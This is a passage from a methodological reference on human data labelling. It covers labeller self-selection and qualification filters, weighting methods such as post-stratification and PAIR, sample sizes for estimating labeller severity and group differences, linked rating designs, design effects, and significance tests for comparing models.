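In the second study, 98% of the workers who left did so at the first statement, so they contributed almost no labels. *In Crowd Veritas* suggests that added questionnaires may have put people off. However, a team that keeps the questionnaire answers can check whether the people who left afterwards differed from those who finished. In the first study, about 27% of workers left straight after an initial questionnaire.

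People also decide when to end a session. The labellers in Liao and colleagues' study chose their own hours. In the larger of the two datasets, the published coefficients imply that a labeller's odds of disagreeing with the majority fell by about 39% over the first 1.6 hours of continuous work and then rose again. The smaller dataset, with 18 labellers, showed no clear pattern once the model allowed for differences between people and images. Even the larger dataset may understate fatigue, because people who tire quickly can stop, so the labels from late in a session come from the most resilient people.

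### Qualification tests and filters

The requester, the person or company that pays for the labels, also selects labellers. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) tracked workers in a project to find faults in computer programs. Of 3,000 people who agreed to take part, 1,698 took the requester's qualifying test, 648 passed it, and 497 completed at least one task. The test removed 1,050 people, and another 1,453 dropped out on their own, either before taking it or after passing it.

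Among 106 people who gave a reason for quitting, 69 said that the work was too difficult. Self-selection does not remove the need for a test, however, because crowd workers often misjudge their own competence and take on tasks beyond it, even though they want to protect their reputation. Overconfident workers therefore stay when a task is too hard for them.

A common filter on Amazon's crowd-work platform, Mechanical Turk, admits only people with a minimum number of approved tasks, often 5,000. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates from workers' forum posts that reaching 5,000 takes about 2.25 months, mostly on poorly paid work. The filter therefore excludes people who can't afford to work for low pay for that long, whatever their skill.

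The same study tested whether the filter improves quality. It recruited workers for two tasks, finding every mention of a person or thing in a text and rating sentiment, with about 15 people in each of 15 combinations of experience and approval rate. Workers with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both tasks. Among those above 99%, more experienced workers did better at finding mentions, but not consistently better at rating sentiment. The study concludes that requesters could lower the experience threshold to 2,500 tasks without losing much quality.

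Experienced workers may do better partly because those who expect to do badly return the task. On the harder task, 657 people opened the assignment and returned it without completing it, about three times as many as the 216 who completed it. Returns were most common in the groups that scored best.

When a task asks for opinions, a test can also select labellers by their views. Suppose the test has ten comments, the pass mark is nine, and the answer key comes from a lenient expert. If two of the comments are harmful only by a severe standard, a careful labeller who applies that standard scores eight and fails. The labellers who pass would agree closely with each other, but would mark 20% of comments as harmful instead of the population's 30%. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* warns of this kind of bias and suggests weighting the responses of those who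 pass, which can't help if nobody with the severe standard passes.

Some filters select for a quality only indirectly related to labelling. Anthropic assessed its most prolific workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, because it conjectured that people who write well also judge answers well.

### Post-stratification and the PAIR study

Survey researchers have long adjusted for unrepresentative samples with post-stratification. They divide people into groups and give each group the weight:

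weight = share of the population / share of the pool

In the example, lenient people are two thirds of the pool and half of the population, so their weight is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. Severe people are one third of the pool and the other half of the population, so their weight is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. With these weights, and counting each person once, the share of comments marked as harmful is 2/3 × 0.75 × 20% + 1/3 × 1.5 × 40% = 30%, which matches the population's figure.

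Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether this also works for training a classifier. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies the labels of under-represented people. Only the relative size of the weights matters, so the researchers multiplied 0.75 and 1.5 by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each label from the under-represented type then appears twice in the training data.

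They started with 3,000 tweets from the screen-layout experiment described earlier and used 12 real labels per tweet to calculate the share of people who found it offensive. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of two types. The lenient type's probability of marking a tweet was the real share minus a fixed shift, and the severe type's was the real share plus the same shift, within the limits of 0 and 1. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. For each shift, they built four datasets:

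| Training data | Labels per tweet | Lenient type | Severe type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Unrepresentative, fewer labels | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Unrepresentative, same number of labels | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted by PAIR | 12 | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They repeated the procedure for hate speech and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, five times on each dataset. They measured calibration as the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the average share of people who marked the tweets.

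As the shift grew, calibration for offensive language got worse in both unrepresentative datasets but not in the adjusted one, which closely tracked the representative one. F1 scores fell in all four datasets as the shift grew and hardly differed between them.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. With two lenient labels for every severe one, a shift of 30 points lowers the average label by about 10 points, so a model that learns the average will predict about 10 points too low. But a 10-point drop changes a yes/no verdict only for tweets that 50% to 60% of people would mark, so a score based on verdicts changes little. According to the appendix to the corrected paper, the average error per tweet followed the pattern of the F1 scores, not that of the overall calibration. PAIR therefore clearly helps researchers estimate what share of tweets people find offensive, but the study gives less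 reason to expect better judgements of individual tweets.

Replication did not clearly help with hate speech. The adjusted data did about as well as the unrepresentative data, and for shifts of 10 to 20 points the representative data gave the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation. The benchmark probably contributed too, because the calibration formula compares predictions with the original share of hateful labels, not the share in the simulated population. If nobody had marked a tweet as hateful, the original share is 0. A shift of 30 points leaves the lenient type's probability at 0 but raises the severe type's to 30%, so the simulated population's average is 15%. A pool with too few severe people then looks better calibrated, because its average of 10% is closer to 0.

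Tweets that 40% to 60% of people had marked do not have this problem, because no shift in the study is large enough to take them to 0 or 1. For the 360 such tweets labelled for hate speech, the adjusted and representative data both appeared to do better than the unrepresentative data. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers simulated each dataset only once. The simulation also guarantees that weighting by type is the right correction, because its labellers differ only in type.

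### Weighting real preference data

Sana and colleagues weighted the participants in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people from several countries compared chatbot answers. They wanted the weighted group to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They designed a lottery over panels of 145 people that met quotas for all seven, and weighted each person by their chance of selection. They then used a language model to evaluate the resulting chatbots against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write.

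The chatbot trained on weighted data beat the one trained on unweighted data in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). This small gain reflects the effect of two changes, because the weighted version also gave each person one voice. A chatbot trained on a single panel of 145 people beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons. Better representation is unlikely to explain the difference between 52.0% and 61.8%, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average over all possible panels. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or repeated training on a smaller dataset may have helped.

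### The argument for weighting

The case for weighting rests on three premises:

1. The target population is the right one.
2. The measured traits explain why some people label and others do not.
3. People who label resemble the people in their group who do not.

If all three hold, the weighted labels show what the target population would have said, apart from chance.

The first premise is open to dispute because a model's users, the people it affects and the general public are different populations. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues explicitly left the choice between them for later work. When a task has a written standard, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the goal is to meet that standard rather than to match any population's average opinion. The reply is that unweighted labels also represent a population, made up of the people who joined, in proportion to how much they labelled,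 and few developers would choose that population on purpose. A team that can't settle on a target population can calculate results for several and see whether the choice matters.

Weighting a pool of labellers to match the public usually relies on demographic traits, which often explain little of how labellers differ. Suppose cyclists are 10% of the public but 40% of a pool that labels bike-lane violations, in every age group. If cyclists see a violation in 60% of photos and others in 30%, the public's figure is 33% and the pool's is 42%. Weighting by age leaves it at 42%, while weighting by whether people cycle gives 33%. A team could measure better traits, such as interest in the topic or motives for taking the work, but it would also need to know how common those traits are in the population, which official statistics rarely show. Some crowd workers also give false answers about themselves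 to protect their privacy.

The third premise is the hardest to check. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online may be quite unlike other 70-year-olds, and a larger weight makes that person's views count for more without making them more typical. The panel of 145 in the PRISM study had a similar problem. It matched US quotas, but only 56 members were in the United States, so a British person of the right age and religion could stand in for an American. Defenders of weighting can reply that ignoring the group's shortage assumes something even less plausible, that its missing members resemble the rest of the pool. A team can test the premise by recruiting a few people from the group another way, such as by invitation and with higher pay, and comparing their labels with those of the volunteers. If a group has no labellers at all, only new recruitment can help.

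### Copied labels are not new data

PAIR turns nine labels per tweet into 12 rows of data, but three of the rows are copies. They give the under-represented group its proper influence without adding any information about what its other members think. The number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

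(6 × 1 + 3 × 2)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 144/18 = 8

The adjusted data are therefore worth eight independent labels per tweet, fewer than the nine that people gave. An analyst who treated the 12 rows as independent would report a standard error about 18% too small. The loss grows with the weights. If a group's only labeller gets a weight of 20, that person's misreadings and personal tastes count 20 times as the group's opinion.

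Copied labels also inflate agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, because each copy agrees perfectly with its original even though no two people have agreed. If a developer copies labels before dividing the rows at random, some test labels will duplicate training labels. Eckman and colleagues avoided this by dividing their data by tweet. Using the weights directly in training has the same effect as copying, without adding rows.

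## How many labellers and labels it takes to estimate labeller effects

Four people who label 1,000 comments each produce as many labels as 1,000 people who label four each, but the first dataset gives better estimates of each person's marking rate, and the second gives a better estimate of how much labellers vary. Suppose people mark 30% of comments as harmful on average, with a standard deviation across labellers of ten percentage points. The standard error of each person's marking rate is about 1.4 points with four people and 23 points with 1,000. The standard error of the estimated labeller variance is 83% of the true variance with four people and 30% with 1,000. Estimating group differences or confusion matrices requires different numbers of labellers and labels. The examples below use the same 30% rate and ten-point standard deviation unless they state otherwise.

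### One labeller's shift

The standard error of a person's marking rate *p* after *n* labels is:

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

At a rate of 30%, 50 labels give a standard error of 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 43%. With 200 labels the standard error falls to 3.2 points, and lowering it to 1.5 points takes about 930 labels.

These figures assume that each labeller's comments are a random sample from the same pool.

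Comparisons between labellers are more precise, as well as fairer, when they label the same comments. Suppose two people each mark 30% of comments and disagree on 20% of the ones they share. If they label separate sets of 50 comments, the difference between their marking rates has a standard error of √(0.42/50), or 9.2 percentage points. If they label the same 50, only the comments they disagree on contribute to the difference, and the standard error falls to √(0.20/50), or 6.3 points. The shared design therefore needs only 0.20/0.42 = 48% as many labels for the same precision. Since 0.42 is also the rate at which the two would disagree by chance, this fraction equals 1 minus kappa. The benefit of sharing comments therefore grows as agreement rises above chance, and there is none when people agree only by chance.

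An analyst can also compare a labeller with everyone else who labelled the same comments:

| What the analyst compares each label with | Standard error with 50 labels | Labels for a standard error of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the person's own rate on random comments) | 6.5 points | 933 |
| Two other labels on the same comment | 5.5 points | 667 |
| Four other labels on the same comment | 5.0 points | 556 |
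| Very many other labels on the same comment | 4.5 points | 444 |

The table leaves out the severities of the other labellers. These severities add little error if many different people supply the other labels, but a lot if the same two colleagues always do.

Sarumi and colleagues found similar diminishing returns in models that predict individual people's labels. On most of their seven datasets, the gain from knowing the labeller's identity levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per person. By then, the standard error of a labeller's rate is only a third of the ten-point spread between people, so further labels add little information about that person's general severity.

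### The spread across labellers

When each person has given so many labels that their own rate is almost certain, the precision of the estimated labeller variance depends only on the number of labellers, *J*. Its standard error, as a fraction of the true variance, is about:

√( 2 / (*J* − 1) )

| Labellers | Relative standard error of the variance | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
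|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.91 to 1.11 |

If the spread between labellers is estimated at ten points from only four labellers, the true spread could be anywhere from 6 to 37 points. *Two Emojis of Difference* had only three labellers, and differences between them accounted for 29.1% of the variance in its ratings. Even if the other sources of variance were known exactly, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 10% to 94%.

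The formula assumes that severities follow a normal distribution. A few extremely severe or lenient labellers make the estimate less stable, because it depends on how many of them happen to be in the sample. If severities followed Student's *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom, the relative standard error with 50 labellers would be about 32% instead of 20%.

When people give fewer labels, chance differences between their rates add to the uncertainty. The relative standard error is then roughly:

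√( 2 / (*J* − 1) ) × ( 1 + remainder variance / (*n* × labeller variance) )

In the running example, the remainder variance of a single label is 0.20 and the labeller variance is 0.10² = 0.01, a ratio of 20. With a budget of 2,000 labels:

| Labellers | Labels each | Relative standard error of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 85% |
| 10 | 200 | 52% |
| 20 | 100 | 39% |
| 50 | 40 | 30% |
| 100 | 20 | 29% |
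| 400 | 5 | 38% |

The best number of labels per person is close to the ratio of the two variances, here 20. The smaller the differences between labellers, the more labels each person must give before those differences can be distinguished from chance. Precision changes fairly little near the optimum, so a team that has to train every labeller loses almost no precision by hiring 50 people instead of 100.

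With very few labellers, the usual estimate of the spread between them can also be exactly zero. If the true spread is ten points and each person labels 50 random comments, this happens about 16% of the time with four people and about 2% with ten. Chew and colleagues, whose estimates came from four people, recommend more labellers, crossed designs and repeated measurements for studies of labelling errors.

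The datasets that Sarumi and colleagues used show how differently real projects divide their labels. The last two columns apply the formulas above to each dataset's size, as if all had the same 30% rate and ten-point spread:

| Dataset | Labellers | Average labels each | Standard error of one person's rate | Relative standard error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS (sexism in Arabic tweets) | 3 | 943 | 1.5 points | 102% |
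| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 1,120 | 1.4 points | 64% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 8 | 1,521 | 1.2 points | 54% |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | 4,807 | 0.7 points | 34% |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 2,576 | 0.9 points | 16% |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 66 | 5.7 points | 6% |
| Social Chemistry (blame in personal disputes) | 2,500 | 47 | 6.7 points | 4% |

Only GoEmotions does reasonably well on both measures, and it took about 211,000 labels. The number of labels per person also varies widely within some datasets. In MD-Agreement, the mean was 66 and the standard deviation was 144, so most people probably gave far fewer than 66 labels.

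### Rules of thumb

Textbooks often recommend 30 groups for multilevel models, and in a study of labeller effects each labeller is a group. Maas and Hox tested such advice by simulating data with 30, 50 or 100 groups. They report in *Sufficient Sample Sizes for Multilevel Modeling* (2005) that samples of 50 groups or fewer gave biased standard errors for group-level quantities.

The formula for the variance suggests that an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the variance estimated from 30 labellers will miss the true value about 8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Nearly all the misses occur because the interval is too low. With 100 labellers, the interval misses about 6% of the time. A better method of calculating the interval, such as the one used for the table of multiples above, largely fixes this if severities follow a bell curve.

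However, it doesn't make the estimate itself more precise. With 30 labellers, the interval for the standard deviation still runs from 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate. That is narrow enough to distinguish a spread of ten points from one of two, but not to tell whether a new training course has reduced the spread from ten to eight. Thirty labellers are therefore a reasonable minimum for describing a pool, but far too few for comparing the spread in two pools.

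For labels per person, Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, from the makers of Facets, a program for many-facet Rasch models, recommends at least 30 observations of each element (such as a labeller or an item) for robust estimates. Thirty yes/no labels at a rate of 30% give a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, or 0.40 logits. The two people at the start of this reference, who marked 20% and 40% of the comments, differed by 0.98 logits. If each had labelled 30 different comments, the standard error of that difference would have been 0.59, too large to rule out chance. Ratings with several categories usually contain more information than yes/no labels, so 30 harm labels usually give a less precise estimate than 30 of the essay scores in Winsteps' example.

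### Differences between groups of labellers

To find out whether moderators with legal training are more severe than those without, a team needs enough people in each group, because training varies only between people. With *G* people per group and *n* labels each, the standard error of the difference is:

√( 2 × (labeller variance + remainder variance / *n*) / *G* )

More labels shrink only the second variance. With 20 people per group, even unlimited labels leave a standard error of 3.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, so this study could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. The number of people needed to detect a five-point difference is:

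| Labels per person | People per group | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 189 | 3,780 |
| 50 | 88 | 8,800 |
| 200 | 70 | 28,000 |
| Unlimited | 63 | – |

Going from 50 to 200 labels per person triples the total and saves only 18 people per group.

Even a large dataset can have too few labellers from a small group to estimate that group's average severity precisely. In the chatbot safety study by Homan and colleagues, labellers' severity had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the underlying scale, and ten labellers were Indigenous. The standard error of their average severity is therefore at least 0.9/√10 = 0.28, however many conversations each of them rated. That is larger than the difference of 0.22 that the study estimated between women and men.

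Some researchers look for disagreement between groups on individual items instead. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measures how polarised the labels on an item are and how much of that polarisation is attributable to labeller groups. It found that precision improved very little beyond about 20 labellers per item, and concluded that 20 are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate. But 20 are not enough to compare two groups on one comment. If they split into two groups of ten and about half of each group mark the comment, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The method can still find a pattern that recurs across many comments, but it can't show that a particular comment divides the groups.

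### Slopes, and samples of items

A labeller's random slope is their extra reaction to a certain kind of comment. Measuring it as precisely as their general severity takes about four times as many labels, because the slope is a difference between two averages that each use only half the labels. Suppose slopes also vary by ten points across people, and 50 people each label 25 comments that mock a religion and 25 that don't. The estimated variance in severity then has a relative standard error of 28%, while the estimated variance in slopes has one of 53%. Reducing the second figure to 28% takes 200 labels per person.

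Comparing slopes between groups is even harder. With 50 labels per person, a study needs 164 people in each group to detect that older people react five points more strongly to religious mockery than younger people do, compared with 88 to detect a five-point difference in their general severity.

Those figures assume plenty of comments of each kind. If a study uses only eight religious and eight political jokes, its conclusion also depends on which jokes the team happened to pick. Suppose the gap between older and younger people has a standard deviation of ten points across jokes of the same kind. Even with unlimited labellers, the difference between the two kinds then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.10²/8) = 0.05, or 5 points. If the true difference is ten points, the chance of detecting it is at most about half. With 32 jokes of each kind, that limit rises to about 98%. The number of stimuli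 limits psychology experiments in the same way, and researchers often recruit many more people than they prepare stimuli.

Individual labellers are easiest to compare when they label the same comments, but conclusions about kinds of comment are firmest when the study covers many different comments. If 60 people label 40 comments each, the study covers 40 comments when everyone labels the same set and 2,400 in a nested design, where each person labels a different set. A compromise is to divide the people at random into six blocks of ten and give each block its own 40 comments, for a total of 240. The blocks need some comments in common if the team wants to compare people across them.

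### Confusion matrices and rare labels

The number of labels behind a confusion matrix matters less than the number in its emptiest row. Suppose a labeller has labelled 200 comments, of which 5% are truly harmful, and is right about 80% of the harmful comments and 90% of the rest. Specificity rests on 190 comments and has a standard error of 2.2 points. Sensitivity rests on ten comments, and its standard error is 12.6 points. To bring that down to five points, the person would have to see 64 harmful comments, which takes this many labels:

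| Share of comments that are truly harmful | Labels needed from one person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 128 |
| 20% | 320 |
| 5% | 1,280 |
| 1% | 6,400 |

Winsteps recommends at least ten observations of each category on a rating scale. That may be enough to locate a threshold for a whole pool of labellers, but as the example shows, ten harmful comments give little information about one person's sensitivity.

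Matrices with many categories become sparse even when no category is rare. With ten equally common categories and 200 labels, each row has 20 labels to divide among ten cells. If someone labels cats as dogs 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the error never appears in their data. These calculations assume that the true labels are known. When the Dawid–Skene method infers them, the estimates are less precise, especially if few other people labelled the rare items.

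Hierarchical models help by partially pooling the labellers' estimates, but the team still needs enough labellers to estimate the distribution of labeller effects. If sensitivity varies by ten points across 50 labellers and each has seen ten harmful comments, the estimated variance between labellers has a relative standard error of about 53%.

Selecting comments so that rare categories are better represented reduces the number of labels needed. If the team uses a classifier to build a set in which half the comments are harmful, 200 labels are enough for a standard error of four points. However, the classifier will mostly find obvious cases, so labellers may look more sensitive than they would be on the harmful comments it misses. They may also change their standards when half of what they read is harmful.

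### Disconnected sets of labellers

No sample is large enough to compare two labellers if nothing links them, as when one person labelled all the football posts and another all the politics posts. A Winsteps slide presentation calls such data disconnected and gives an example in which one group of raters scored students in California and a separate group scored students in New York.

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that disconnection in a dataset doesn't change standard errors, fit statistics or comparisons within each connected set, so it can go unnoticed. Only comparisons between sets become meaningless, because Facets then reports one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. Facets also reports the separate sets, but an analyst who writes a custom model has to check for them.

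To check whether a dataset is connected, one can start with any labeller and list everything that person labelled, then add everyone else who labelled any of those items, then everything those people labelled, and so on until nobody new appears. If any labellers are still missing from the list, the dataset is disconnected.

Disconnection can also happen by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes projects in which two people rate each item and are supposed to change partners every session. If nobody supervises them, they may keep the same partner throughout, so that no pair shares any items with another pair. Agreement statistics still look normal because every item has two labels.

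Random assignment can partly replace linking items. Uto (2020) notes in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* that two tests need no linking if their examinees, raters and tasks come from equal distributions. In a labelling project, that means assigning both labellers and comments to the sets at random. The two sets of labellers will still differ somewhat by chance. With ten labellers in each set and a spread of ten points in severity, the sets' average severity typically differs by about 4.5 points.

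### Strong and weak links

A connected design can still compare some labellers imprecisely. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of what makes people want to dance, 99 people each rated four pieces of music, sharing two with the person before and two with the person after. The last person shared two pieces with the first, which closed the ring. This connects everyone with only four ratings each, but a comparison between people on opposite sides of the ring runs through about 49 intermediate comparisons in either direction, and each adds error. If all the links are equally noisy, the standard error of that comparison is about five times as large as for two neighbours. A multilevel model reduces the error by pulling all severities towards the average, but each estimate then depends mostly on that average.

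When most items get only one label, it works better for all labellers to label the same small set of items. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) compared ways of assigning raters to examinees. When only some examinees had two or more raters, a linking set that all raters scored gave the smallest standard errors.

When every examinee had two raters, DeMars and colleagues found slightly larger standard errors if each rater shared one examinee with each of many other raters than if each shared many examinees with only two. This is surprising, because error builds up in the ring, where people have only two partners. The reason may be that the standard errors in a Rasch program don't fully include the uncertainty of the links, which would explain why they don't change even when raters are completely disconnected.

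There is no well-founded minimum for the number of linking items. Uto points out that a common recommendation of five shared raters and five shared tasks came without justification. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, a study of clinical exams, mentions guidance that 7% of the data is enough but calls the evidence for it very sparse. In one simulation it reviews, estimates based on three, six or eight linking performances per examiner correlated at 0.99 or higher. In another, estimates became steadily less consistent as the number of linking performances fell.

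*Strengthening the Ties That Bind* reports that benchmark sets of up to six recordings, rated by everyone who scored a spoken English test, were enough to place all raters and examinees on a single scale. Measuring each rater's severity well is a stricter requirement. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that smaller linking sets affected estimates for raters more than estimates for examinees and tasks, though the rater estimates were still quite robust. Much of this literature focuses mainly on fair scores for examinees, so its minimums may be too low for studying the labellers themselves.

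For yes/no labels, the earlier formula for shared comments gives a more direct answer. If each person labels 100 comments and 7% are linking items, any two people share seven. At a disagreement rate of 20%, the difference between two people on those seven comments has a standard error of 17 points. If the other 93 comments are a random sample for each person, they give a standard error of 6.7 points on their own, and the linking items add little precision. If each person chose their own comments or received a different topic, only the linking items allow a fair comparison, and it would take about 44 of them to reach a standard error of 6.7 points.

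### Simulating a plan before collecting labels

These formulas treat one problem at a time, but a real project has unequal workloads, drop-outs, sparse overlap and yes/no labels all at once. A simulation can include them all. The team invents labellers with known severities, generates the labels they would give, and checks how well the planned analysis recovers those severities.

Uto used this approach to study linking. The simulation drew true values for examinees, raters and tasks, generated ratings from them, estimated the values from those ratings and averaged the error over 30 repetitions. Uto counted a link as accurate if the error was no larger than is normal when no linking is needed. Thirty repetitions can be enough to estimate an average error, but not to estimate power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If the true power is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 7 points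 with 30 repetitions and 1.3 points with 1,000.

When planning the size of a study, the choice of what to detect matters as much as the calculation. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculated before its study that 200 dialogues with five raters each would give 80% power to detect an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06. That is enough to detect whether the ratings contain any information about the dialogues, but at 0.06 the average of five ratings would have a reliability of only 0.24. The calculation also concerned differences between dialogues, so it doesn't show how precisely the study could estimate differences between raters.

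Suppose a company wants to know how much its moderators differ and whether those with legal training are more severe. It plans to hire 30 people with the training and 30 without. Each will label 100 comments, made up of 20 that everyone labels and 80 drawn at random from a pool of 2,400, so that each comment in the pool gets two labels. A simulation of this plan has seven steps:

1. Draw 60 severities from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.65 logits. Add 0.165 for people with legal training and subtract 0.165 for the others, which produces a gap of about five points.
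2. Draw the harmfulness of 2,420 comments from a normal distribution with a mean of −1.18 and a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, which produces an overall marking rate of about 30%.
3. Assign comments to people exactly as planned, including the expected drop-outs.
4. For each assignment, add severity and harmfulness, convert the sum to a probability and draw a yes or no.
5. Fit the model intended for the real data.
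6. Record the error in each person's severity, the estimated labeller standard deviation, and whether the interval for the effect of training excludes zero.
7. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of runs in which the interval excludes zero is the power.

A second set of runs with no training effect should produce a false alarm about 5% of the time. The results should also include runs in which the software fails to fit the model, because this could happen with the real data too.

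The formulas predict roughly what such a simulation would find for this plan and three alternatives, if everyone finishes:

| Plan | Total labels | Standard error of one person's rate | Relative standard error of the variance | Power to detect a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, 100 labels each | 6,000 | 4.6 points | 22% | 42% |
| 60 people, 200 labels each | 12,000 | 3.2 points | 20% | 45% |
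| 120 people, 50 labels each | 6,000 | 6.5 points | 18% | 64% |
| 300 people, 20 labels each | 6,000 | 10.2 points | 16% | 86% |

The original plan estimates individual labellers and the spread across the pool fairly well, but it would detect a five-point training effect less than half the time. Doubling the labels per person barely helps. Spreading the original 6,000 labels over 300 people solves the problem if that many people are available, but it reveals very little about any one of them.

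If a third of the labellers in the original plan dropped out after ten labels each and the others made up the difference, the total would still be 6,000 labels, but the power would fall to about 37%.

The result depends most on the assumed spread between labellers. If the true standard deviation is five points, the original plan has a power of 82%, but if it is 15 points, the power is only 24%. The company should therefore run the simulation with several values. A pilot with four moderators would not narrow the range much, since its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. A large earlier dataset on a similar task is a better source, provided it records who gave each label. Pandita and colleagues resample directly from such datasets, so they don't have to assume that severities follow a bell curve. However, resampling can only reproduce the kinds of people who took part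 in the earlier project. If none of them had legal training, the company still has to guess how much legally trained labellers differ from one another.

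## Dividing a labelling budget when models are compared

Labeller effects matter when a team compares two models, even though the team usually has no interest in how severe its labellers are. These effects make the result less certain than the number of labels suggests, and they affect how the team should divide a fixed budget among items, labellers and repeat labels on the same item.

### The design effect

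Suppose every label has variance σ² and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of one person's *m* labels contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

variance of the sum = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the labels were independent, the variance would be *m*σ². The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The same factor applies to an average over many labellers, so dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

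If 50 people give 100 labels each and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 5,000 labels are then equivalent to about 840 independent ones, and a formula that assumes independence gives a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. More labels from the same 50 people would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent labels cannot exceed 50/0.05 = 1,000. If 500 people gave ten labels each, the 5,000 labels would be equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones.

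When group sizes differ, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average size for *m*. This works badly when labellers have very unequal workloads, because most labels come from people who labelled far more than the average number. The correct value of *m* is the mean × (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²). For the CIFAR-10N workers described earlier, this is about 740, compared with an average of 201. At a correlation of 0.05, it raises the design effect from 11 to 38.

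The same formula applies when one language model judges an item many times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the design effect separately for items with correct and incorrect answers. Pooling them would make a judge that accepted the correct answers and rejected the incorrect ones appear to have highly correlated errors.

### When the same people rate both models

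The design effect suits one model's average score, or a comparison of models rated by different people. It can be badly wrong when the models share raters or prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Responses to the same prompt were correlated, so the 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of only 407 for overall estimates. But every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts cancelled out when models were compared. Applying the design effect to those comparisons would have widened margins of error that should have been narrower.

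Labellers' severity cancels in the same way. If labeller *i* rates model A's answer to item *j*, the rating is:

rating(*i*, *j*, A) = quality(A) + item(*j*) + shift(*i*) + preference(*i*, A) + remainder(*i*, *j*, A)

Subtracting a labeller's rating of model B's answer from their rating of model A's on the same item removes the item term and the labeller's shift. The difference between preference(*i*, A) and preference(*i*, B) remains, and only more labellers can average it out.

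The design effect is useful again when the analyst applies it to the A-minus-B differences, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does for repeated runs of the same programming task. For labellers, ρ is then the share of the variance in those differences that is due to variation between labellers.

Severity does not cancel when classifiers are scored against the labels. If classifier A flags a comment and classifier B does not, the comment's label determines which of them is counted as correct. Severe labellers (here, people who mark more comments as harmful) will more often agree with A, so their severity favours the classifier that flags more.

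### Significance tests over items and over labellers

*Two Emojis of Difference* shows how much such preferences can matter. Its three raters judged all eight systems on all 290 sentences. An ordinary paired test over sentences found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, but a test that treated the three raters as the sample found none. All three raters agreed on the better system in only five pairs. Leaving out one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out another moved it to last.

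The raters differed partly in how they reacted to length. Each additional emoji raised one person's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and made no clear difference to the third's.

A test over sentences shows whether these three raters would probably prefer the same system on other sentences, which is enough if nobody else's opinion matters. A test over raters shows whether other people would probably prefer it too. But with three raters, an average difference must be 4.3 times its standard error to be significant, compared with about two times for a large sample. This test could therefore easily miss real differences, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the systems are equally good.

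Rating more sentences would not have solved the problem. The published variances imply that the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 0.22 points, which would fall only to 0.21 with unlimited sentences. The best and worst systems were 0.34 points apart. The paper estimates that a reliable ranking (a coefficient of 0.8) would take 27 raters. That number is probably too low, because the calculation treats the observed gaps between systems as real, and we would expect three raters' differing preferences alone to produce gaps at least as large.

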